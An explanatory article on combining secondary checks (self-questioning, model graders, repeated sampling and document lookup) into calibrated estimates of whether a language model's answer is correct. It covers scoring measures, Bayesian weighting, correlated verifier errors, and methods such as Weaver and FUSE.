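# Estimating whether a language model's answer is correct from secondary checks

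## What secondary checks are and how their estimates are scored

Language models answer technical questions in the same fluent prose whether the answer is right or wrong, so people who depend on those answers run further checks. They ask the model about its own claims, have a second model grade the reply, ask the same question several times, or search reference documents. Each of these is a *secondary check* on the *primary answer*, the model's reply to the user's question. A program then combines the results into a *correctness estimate*, a number (ideally a probability) that indicates how likely the primary answer is to be correct. The estimate usually helps people decide whether to use the answer as it stands or send it to someone who knows the subject.

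### From question to decision

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall in professional subjects, includes a sample question on the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Heating value is the heat a fuel gives off when it burns, and a Btu is a unit of heat. The right answer is 24.8. The sample wrong answer, 28.0, looks plausible, but an engineer who used it in an energy balance would overstate the heat from the coke by 13%.

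In this made-up but realistic run, the model answers 28.0 million Btu per short ton of coke. It explains that coke is almost pure carbon, that carbon gives off about 14,000 Btu per pound, and that a short ton is 2,000 pounds. The multiplication and the figure for carbon are correct, but roughly a tenth of ordinary coke is ash, which doesn't burn.

A checking program first breaks the explanation into *atomic claims*, single statements that someone could check separately. The four claims here are the purity of coke, the heat of carbon, the weight of a short ton and the product. The program turns each into a *verification question*, such as "How much ash does coal coke usually contain?", and asks the model these questions one at a time, without showing it the original answer. A *verifier*, any model or program that returns a verdict or a score, then compares the replies with the claims. Three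 of the four claims pass, which gives a score of 0.75. The purity claim fails because the model now gives an ash content of about 10%.

A second model, given the question and the answer, grades the answer at 0.70. The program also runs the original question ten more times and gets 28.0, the primary answer, six times, 24.8 three times and 26.0 once, so the agreement with the primary answer is 0.60.

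A plain average of the three scores is 0.68. If the engineer's firm accepts answers at 0.80 and above, this one goes to a person, who will catch the error, but if the threshold is 0.65, the wrong figure goes into the energy balance. If a fourth check searches an energy handbook and finds a table listing 24.8, a sensible combining rule gives that result far more weight than the other three together, and the estimate drops close to zero.

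The first three checks wrongly favoured the answer for the same reason. Treating coke as pure carbon is a tempting shortcut, and a second model trained on similar text is likely to take it too. The checks are therefore not *conditionally independent*, meaning that even if we knew whether the answer was correct, one check's result would still give us information about another's. Three favourable results that rest on the same shortcut are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

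### Errors, hallucinations and averages

The figure of 28.0 is an error, and most researchers would also call it a hallucination. The two terms don't always cover the same cases, and researchers disagree about where they differ. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. By this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination. In one example, a model names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. They call this an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the model names Charles Dickens as the author. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) also count logically contradictory content, which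 would include some simple reasoning errors.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a much narrower definition, in which only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination. A wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 28.0" would be an error but not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. These definitions share the idea of a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but each study sets its own boundaries for what counts.

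Where researchers draw the boundary between hallucination and expressed uncertainty affects the results. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, all but one of whom said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty. Four said their own work had done so. The team then re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When one of the prompts invited the models to admit ignorance, the seven uncertainty-based detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.57 to questions where the model did so and 0.42 to questions where it was confidently wrong. The detectors varied widely around those averages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.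 But a detector can evidently score well by flagging replies that amount to "I don't know", which people can recognize without a detector.

A correctness estimate also differs from a model's average accuracy on a topic. If a model gets 70% of questions about fuel properties right, then 0.70 is a fair first guess for the coke answer. But it is an equally fair first guess for every other answer about fuel properties, so it doesn't help the engineer choose which ones to look up. Checks on a particular answer are meant to move its estimate away from that average, up if the answer is right and down if it is wrong.

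### Four kinds of check

The checks in the coke example cover the main kinds, and they differ in what a user must have to hand.

- Questioning the answer's claims means generating verification questions about what the answer or its explanation asserts and comparing the replies with the original, as in the procedure called Chain-of-Verification; it needs only the ability to send text to the model and read text back.
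- Grading the finished answer means asking a model how likely the whole answer is to be right; the same model can do it from text alone, though many systems bring in a second model.
- Comparing repeated answers means putting the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree, for instance by *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely they differ in meaning; it needs text and several times the computing cost, plus some way to judge that "24.8" and "about 24.8 million Btu" are the same answer.
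- Comparing claims with documents means finding passages that bear on each claim and judging whether they support it; it needs a collection of documents that covers the subject, a search tool and a verifier.

The grading and repetition checks can also use *token probabilities*, the probabilities that a model assigned to each word or word fragment as it wrote. For example, a grader might write "true" or "false", and the program would use the probability of "true" as the score. Some commercial services do not release these probabilities, in which case the program can use *verbalised confidence*, a percentage that the model gives when asked how confident it is.

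Alansari and Luqman sort the methods somewhat differently, by technique, and conclude that none performs well in all circumstances. Checking an answer against documents is only as reliable as the documents. Methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty often fail when the model is confident and wrong. Consistency checks are poor at catching subtle factual errors, and their results depend heavily on how the researcher varies the prompts and samples the answers. The two authors suggest combining methods whose weaknesses differ, which is the main argument for running several checks.

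Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong answers: semantic illusions, which become correct under a rephrasing of the question, a changed instruction or a different sampling setting, and confabulations, which stay wrong under every variation. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most questions stably. The coke answer looks like a semantic illusion, since three of the ten repeats gave 24.8. Had all ten given 28.0, the repetition check would have counted as strong evidence for the wrong figure.

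Inviting the models to say "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of all wrong replies, because most of them became admissions of uncertainty. But the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the confabulations that remained.

### How often the newest models guess

Secondary checks would be much less necessary if leading models reliably declined to answer when they lacked a fact. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers, measures whether they do. The model gets no documents or search tools, and in the original version it is instructed to answer only if confident, since declining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect,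 and a reply that the model is uncertain without a reliable table counts as not attempted.

From these marks Jackson and colleagues compute a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of guesses among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Because it excludes every question the model got right, a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

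In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test, which removed saturated questions and revised faulty ones. This version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the first version (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The rates below come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

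| Model | Developer | Date of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 17 November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | OpenAI | 17 November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 28 October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 28 October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 28 October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Google | 28 October | 4% |

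Google's figures show that a low error rate is achievable, though it may come with fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, answered 79% correctly. The benchmark's net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable's is 67, so it must have got about 12% of the questions wrong, or roughly 13% of those it attempted, leaving partial answers aside. The same calculation for Carbon, whose net score is 54, gives about 7%. A user of Fable gets many more right answers but also more confident wrong ones, and can't tell them apart on the surface. A good secondary check would be worth running at an error rate of about one in eight attempted answers.

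The questions are hard, and the models had to answer them from memory. Most would presumably do better with search tools. Models' knowledge has also improved a lot. The best net score on the original version was 4.8 in November 2025, and the newer question set is harder for most models. Their tendency to guess has changed less, at least outside Google.

Published hallucination rates also need careful reading because developers report their own. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found a rate of 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in a later one. Artificial Analysis reports 50% for the same model. With differences this large, readers can't use the rates to compare models without knowing which questions each developer asked and what it counted in the denominator.

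### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. (Experts sometimes disagree about which answers are correct, but we assume here that they agree.) A checking system flags every answer whose estimate falls below a chosen threshold. It flags 40 answers, 24 of which are wrong.

*Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the system flagged, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that were wrong, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. The other 16 flagged answers are *false alarms*, correct answers that a person has to review unnecessarily, and they make up 23% of the 70 correct answers. The 60 unflagged answers include 6 errors, so they are 90% accurate, compared with 70% for the model's answers overall, but reaching that accuracy means setting aside 40 answers for review.

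Precision depends heavily on how many of the answers are wrong. If the same system checks a better model that makes only 5 errors in 100 answers, it catches 4 of them and raises about 22 false alarms. Its precision falls to roughly 15%, although the system itself is no worse. Some papers instead calculate precision and recall for finding correct answers, which gives the same system different scores. In the first example, precision would then be 54 out of 60 and recall 54 out of 70.

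All of these figures belong to one threshold. Researchers who want to judge the estimates themselves mostly use two other measures.

The first concerns *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the answers given 80%, about 80% should be correct. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sums up the departures from this. One sorts the answers into groups with similar estimates, takes the gap in each group between the average estimate and the share that is correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

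ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average estimate|

Zero is perfect.

The second measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, there are 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A score of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

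A system that gives every one of the 100 answers an estimate of 0.70 has an ECE of 0, the best possible score, because all the answers fall in one group whose average estimate and share correct are both 0.70. But its AUROC is 0.5, because all 2,100 pairs are ties. The system accepts all 100 answers or refers all 100, whatever threshold the user picks.

A system could instead give each correct answer 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.5. Every correct answer then scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.55 would separate them perfectly. But the probabilities are badly off. The 70 answers at 0.6 are all correct, a gap of 0.4, and the 30 answers at 0.5 are all wrong, a gap of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. A user who treated the numbers as accurate probabilities and accepted only answers at 0.8 or above would send all 100 to a person, including the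 70 correct answers that the system had separated from the wrong ones.

The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the estimates. If the analyst put estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 in one broad group, the average estimate would be 0.57, the share correct would be 0.70, and the ECE would fall to 0.13 even though the system hadn't changed.

A study of secondary checks therefore has to report both calibration and AUROC, because a system can do well on either one and still fail seriously on the other. Poor calibration is the less serious failure because it can be repaired. Someone with a set of already marked answers can relabel the second system's outputs, so that 0.6 becomes a number near 1 and 0.5 a number near 0. Relabelling cannot fix the first system, since it gives right and wrong answers the same number. If a paper reports well-calibrated confidence but no AUROC, its system may have learned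 only the model's average accuracy.

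## How several checks combine into one probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, determines how far a check's result should move an estimate from the model's average accuracy. The formula uses that average, called the *prior*, and the rates at which the check passes correct answers and wrong ones.

### One check and three checks

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about fuel properties correctly, and a check passes 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct and 720 of those pass. The other 200 are wrong and 80 of those pass. So 720 of the 800 answers that pass are correct, and an answer that passes has a 0.90 chance of being correct. Of the 200 answers that fail, 80 are correct, so a failure lowers the estimate to 0.40.

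The calculation is easier to extend if we write it in odds:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of correct answers with this result ÷ share of wrong answers with this result)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A prior of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. A failure has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one sixth, which lowers them to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.40. If a check passes correct and wrong answers equally often, its ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimate.

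When three checks of this quality are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three passes give odds of 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 45.6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98. Two passes and a failure give odds of 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77, slightly below the prior, although a majority vote would count that result in the answer's favour.

If the second and third checks only repeat the first, the same 720 correct answers and 80 wrong ones pass all three, so the estimate is still 0.90. Someone who multiplies the ratios anyway will report 0.98 and expect about one error in 50, when the real rate is one in 10.

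Real checks usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 60 of the 200 wrong answers rest on a tempting shortcut, such as treating coke as pure carbon, and pass each check as often as correct answers do. The other 140 pass only about 19% of the time, which keeps the overall pass rate for wrong answers at 40%. Even if the checks are otherwise independent, about 45 wrong answers will pass all three, along with 583 correct ones, so the estimate is 0.93. Adding more checks of the same kind will hardly change it. The 60 shortcut answers will keep passing at the same rate as the 800 correct ones, so the estimate can never exceed 800 ÷ 860, which is also 0.93. To raise it further, the user needs a check that doesn't rely on the shortcut, such as a look-up in an energy handbook.

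### Why checks share errors

If a model has a fact wrong, it will often get it wrong in every prompt that depends on that fact. Running the same verifier several times does little to correct these systematic mistakes, because repetition only removes the randomness in the verdict. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average of many runs settles on the verifier's expected score, which has the same balance of right and wrong verdicts as a single run.

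A second model also helps less than one might hope, because models are trained in similar ways. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one of those questions, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 models did. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would also be a problem for anyone who uses such a key to judge the checks.

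Some of the overlap in models' errors is predictable from whether the models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87%. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. A strong model used to check another strong model will therefore make fewer mistakes than a weaker checker would, but it may make the same ones as the model it is checking.

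Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this overlap into a count of how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, and then applied a formula from survey statistics:

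effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine real judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real and independent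 panels, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels.

These figures shouldn't be carried over directly to technical questions. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across the three language datasets and a separate test in which the judges compared pairs of answers. Unanimous agreement among models is much weaker evidence than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

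A user who knows which judges tend to err together can correct for it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this with an Ising model, a type of model from physics, which includes terms for how strongly judges agree beyond what the correct answer explains. The paper shows theoretically that weights that assume judges err independently can remain worse than the best possible rule even with infinitely many judges, because redundant agreement is counted as new evidence. The 0.93 ceiling above has a similar cause.

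### Multiplying the probabilities of claims

The simplest way to score an explanation is to estimate the probability that each of its claims is correct and multiply these probabilities. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) used this rule to detect hallucinations in summaries. It defined a hallucination as a claim that the supplied source doesn't support, even if other sources do. A verifier reads each claim with the source, and its probability of writing "Yes" is the claim's score. The product of the scores is the estimate for the summary.

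If ten claims each have a 0.95 probability of being correct and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. George and Stuhlmüller assume independence "for simplicity", but the result depends heavily on it. If one misreading of the source would make all ten claims wrong together, the probability that all are correct is 0.95. If the errors never coincide, it is 0.50. The ten scores alone are consistent with any value in that range.

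This calculation gives the probability that the whole explanation is correct, whereas the Bayesian one combines evidence about a single fact. Each additional check that passes raises the Bayesian estimate, but each additional claim lowers the product because it is another chance to be wrong. If a user splits the same text more finely, into twenty claims, and the scores stay at 0.95, the product is 0.36. The product can also be low when the part the user needs is correct. An engineer who needs only the heating value of coke would discard a correct answer if a mistaken remark about how steelworks use coke lowered the product.

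George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs documents with faithful summaries and subtly altered ones. With GPT-4, the method classified 76.2% correctly, compared with 75.5% for a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step about the whole summary. With the weaker ChatGPT, the method scored 71.2% and the step-by-step prompt scored 61.2%. Asking ChatGPT to list and verify the claims in a single prompt gave only 63.3%, so most of the improvement came from checking the claims separately.

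The two authors also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific abstracts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. That means about a third of the alarms were false, which is a serious weakness for this rule because one false alarm is enough to lower the product for an entire summary. The sample was small, and the verifier is now several generations old.

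### Counting votes

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) weighted every check equally. They created 20 checkers by giving different instructions to two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. One checker might check the mathematics step by step, while another looks for errors in units. Each returns yes or no, and the answer's score is the share of checkers that return yes.

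The method can give an irrelevant check as much weight as a relevant one. In the paper's example, five checkers examined a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and two approved it. One of the two had instructions to check unit conversions, but the problem contained no units, so it found nothing wrong. On this problem, its approval had a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provided no evidence, yet it counted as much as the vote of a checker that had found the mistake.

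Checks should get equal votes when they are equally accurate and independent. Otherwise the appropriate weights can differ greatly. In the example above, a failure divides the odds by 6. If another check passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, its failure divides the odds by only 1.25. Likelihood ratios add on a logarithmic scale, so the first failure should count eight times as much as the second. The share of yes votes also can't be read as the probability that the answer is correct, because four approvals out of five might mean 0.95 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones.

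Lifshitz and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question and picked the one with the most approvals. On 300 competition mathematics questions, this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.7% to 66.0%, compared with 59.0% for choosing its most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54% to 59% on 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but choosing its most common answer did equally well. On a programming test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 92%.

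The method needs some labelled data, because Lifshitz and colleagues used questions with known answers to select the most useful checkers for each subject. These varied sets scored higher than the best single checker, run the same number of times, in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, where the repeated checker scored 55% and the varied set 49%. That test had 100 questions, so the six-point loss and some of the smaller wins are weak evidence of a real difference.

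### Learning the weights from marked answers

If experts have already marked a set of answers, a program can learn the weights from them. *Logistic regression* does this by adding up the check results, each multiplied by its own weight, and converting the total into a probability:

probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))

s₁ and s₂ are the results of the checks, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and a sets the starting level. The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the odds. If the checks are conditionally independent and return only pass or fail, Bayes' rule gives exactly this formula. If a pass is 1 and a failure is 0, the weight of the check in the first example is the logarithm of 2.25 × 6, or about 2.6.

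The regression handles checks that repeat each other better than *naive Bayes*, which estimates each check's pass rates separately and multiplies the likelihood ratios. Naive Bayes would give three identical checks a weight of 2.6 each. A regression fitted to enough marked answers can give them a total weight of 2.6, because that best predicts the marks. With one weight per check, the regression can't capture every form of dependence, but it avoids counting identical checks as separate evidence. VERDI, a method for grading finished answers, also uses a regression.

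Both methods need marked answers, and they do worse when few questions have them. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested both with 33 verifiers and 100 candidate answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, logistic regression picked a correct answer 69.8% of the time with labels for 20% of the questions, but 55.9% of the time with labels for 1%. Naive Bayes fell from 57.6% to 47.2%. On a set of 500 mathematics questions, regression with 1% of the labels was right 70.5% of the time, while the model's first answer was right 78.0% of the time. A user with a handful of marked questions can therefore do worse by fitting weights than by ignoring the verifiers. Having 100 answers to each question doesn't make up for the lack of marked questions, since the answers to one question contain little information about how the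 verifiers behave on others.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

Some users only need to flag suspect answers without sending too many good ones to a person, which doesn't require a probability. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats this as a statistical test whose starting assumption is that the model is answering reliably.

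They first collect a calibration set of questions on which the model is known to be reliable. For each check, they then count how many calibration questions look at least as suspicious as the new one:

p-value = (1 + number at least as suspicious) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

If the set has 999 questions and 9 of them score at least as badly as the new question, the p-value is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.01. A reliable question would score at least this badly only about 1% of the time.

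With several checks, flagging a question whenever any p-value falls below 0.10 would push the false alarm rate far above 10%. Li and colleagues therefore sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own limit. For four checks and a target of 10%, leaving out a small safety margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04 trigger a flag because the third is below 0.036, even though none is below the 0.012 needed to trigger one by itself.

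The checks do not have to be independent, because the limits are strict enough to allow any form of dependence. If the checks were independent, the limits could be about twice as high. The theorem covers only false alarms, not missed hallucinations. The number of hallucinations missed depends on how good the checks are.

Li and colleagues combined four measures of how much 20 repeated answers differ, including semantic entropy. They tested the combination with four open models on two general question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it detected 57% to 71% of the unreliable questions on CoQA and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91 on CoQA and 0.94 to 0.97 on TriviaQA. For three of the four models, the combination had a higher AUROC than any single measure, but only by 0.005 to 0.015, so four measures of the same 20 answers evidently contain little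 more information than the best one.

The combination was more useful for avoiding the worst results when someone doesn't know in advance which measure suits the subject. A simple measure of shared wording detected more unreliable questions than any other method on CoQA for two of the models, but on TriviaQA it detected only 30% for Llama 2, while the combination detected 86%.

Two features of the experiment make the results look stronger than they are. The 1,000 calibration questions were too few for the strong guarantee, so the researchers adjusted the limits until the false-alarm rate came out at 10%. The definition of a reliable question also favoured the four measures, which detect variation among answers. A question counted as reliable only if at least 18 of its 20 answers overlapped sufficiently in wording with the reference answer, so a question with widely varying answers would almost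 automatically count as unreliable.

### Estimating accuracy without marked answers

One can work out how accurate verifiers are from how often they agree, without knowing which answers are correct. Two verifiers that guess at random agree no more often than chance predicts, while two good ones agree more often because both are usually right. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger published the method in 2015, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to language models.

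The method uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers that a verifier passes and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The check in the Bayesian example has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

Count a pass as +1 and a failure as −1, and suppose that half of the answers are correct. If a verifier passes a share s of the correct answers and fails a share t of the wrong ones, its average verdict is 2s − 1 on correct answers and 1 − 2t on wrong ones. Its overall average is halfway between, at s − t. The average for correct answers is therefore above the overall average by

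d = s + t − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

and the average for wrong answers is below it by the same amount.

The *covariance* of two verifiers is the average product of their deviations from their own overall averages. On correct answers the two deviations average d₁ and d₂. On wrong answers they average −d₁ and −d₂, whose product is again d₁d₂. Conditional independence means that the remaining ups and downs of one verifier have no connection with those of the other, so they add nothing on average. This leaves

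covariance = d₁ × d₂ = (2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

where π₁ and π₂ are the balanced accuracies.

Two verifiers give one equation with two unknowns, but three verifiers give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the covariances are 0.48 for the first and second verifiers, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third:

d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32, d₂d₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so d₁ = 0.8. Then d₂ = 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4. Each check's balanced accuracy is (1 + d) ÷ 2, which gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

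The equations also hold if all three values of d are negative, which would make the balanced accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Agreement alone can't distinguish three good verifiers from three that are worse than chance, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance. That assumption may be false on very hard questions with tempting wrong answers.

If correct and wrong answers aren't equally common, the covariance is multiplied by 1 − b², where b is the share correct minus the share wrong. With 80% correct, b is 0.6 and the factor is 0.64. Assuming an equal split in that case would lower the best verifier's estimated accuracy from 0.9 to 0.82. The full method estimates b from how groups of three verifiers vary together.

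Shared errors distort the estimates more. Suppose the second and third verifiers come from the same family and make some of the same mistakes, which raises their covariance from 0.24 to 0.48. The same algebra now gives balanced accuracies of 0.78, 0.92 and 0.78. The first verifier is actually the best, at 0.9, but its estimate falls well below the second's, while the third's rises from 0.7 to equal the first's. The method treats the agreement produced by shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, and so gives the second and third verifiers more weight.

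### Weaver and FUSE

Weaver, a method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses this kind of calculation with few labels. Most of its verifiers are *reward models*, which are trained to score answer quality, and the rest are general language models that return yes or no. Weaver puts all the scores on one scale, converts them to pass or fail, and drops verifiers that pass or fail nearly everything. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions, often five to ten, to estimate the share of correct answers and help set the pass marks. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracy from how often they agree and combines their verdicts with Bayes' rule, assuming conditional independence.

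The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, write 100 answers to each question. Using Weaver to choose among them raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.4% on the 500 mathematics questions, from 82.6% to 94.9% on college-level questions from the benchmark MMLU, and from 69.9% to 90.2% on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, reported accuracy rose from 42.9% to 72.1%, compared with 47.4% when choosing the model's most common answer.

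Weaver's GPQA figure of 72.1% is doubtful. Lee and colleagues got 64.1% when they ran Weaver's published code on the same data. The August 2026 version of the Weaver paper still gives 72.1%, although the curve fitted to the GPQA Diamond results in its appendix levels off at 67%. The 64.1% figure is safer to use, and it is still a gain of more than 20 points.

Much of Weaver's success also comes from preparing the scores. It scored 52.0% on GPQA Diamond with a standard pass mark of 0.5 for every verifier, and the same when it kept all the poor verifiers. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. They report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between verifiers' scores, but this is misleading because large positive and negative correlations can cancel out in an average. Lee and colleagues found such correlations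 between reward models when they examined part of the same data separately for correct and wrong answers.

This dependence is a serious problem for the 2015 method. Lee and colleagues tried it on ten combinations of benchmark and answering model from the Weaver data, and in seven of them its weighting did worse at choosing answers than an unweighted average of the verifiers' scores.

Their own method, FUSE, tries to reduce the damage in three steps, without any labels.

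1. It chooses a pass mark for each verifier that makes the verdicts look as independent as possible. If any three verifiers are conditionally independent, the covariance of all three divided by the covariance of the first two depends only on the third. FUSE calculates this ratio for many different pairs alongside the same third verifier and looks for pass marks that keep it nearly constant.
2. It applies the covariance method to the resulting verdicts to estimate how often each verifier passes correct answers and fails wrong ones.
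3. It uses Bayes' rule on every group of three verifiers and averages the resulting probabilities. These become provisional labels, to which it fits a logistic regression on the original scores.

The last step averages over groups of three, which avoids multiplying 33 likelihood ratios as if the verifiers were all independent. The first step reduces dependence between them but may not eliminate it.

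Lee and colleagues also tested FUSE on newer and harder questions. They used 649 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions across many subjects, keeping only those that Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly at least once in 50 attempts. Seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, checked the answers. They also used 123 problems adapted from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, wrote 50 answers to each problem, and nine open models checked them. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. Regression and Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions.

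| Questions and answering model | Random answer | Plain average | Regression | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 38.4 | 34.3 | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| IMO shortlist, Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

FUSE beat the plain average in all ten settings from the Weaver data, by 0.4 to 8.7 points, and did about as well as Weaver with the larger Llama model. On the olympiad problems, it tied with the average. The nine verifiers there were similar in accuracy and close to conditionally independent, which is when equal weights should work best.

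Humanity's Last Exam is the most relevant test for strong models, and the gains there are small. FUSE beat a random choice by 2.2 points, or about 14 questions, while the plain average and Weaver did slightly worse than random. The scores of four of the stronger verifiers, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were correlated even after Lee and colleagues accounted for whether the answers were correct. This fits the finding that more accurate models share more errors, and it suggests that better weighting can't add much when the same questions are hard for all the available verifiers.

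### Choosing an answer is easier than scoring one

Weaver and FUSE were built mainly to choose the best of 50 or 100 answers to the same question. For that purpose, a score only has to rank a correct answer first within each question. It doesn't have to be a sensible probability or mean the same thing from one question to the next.

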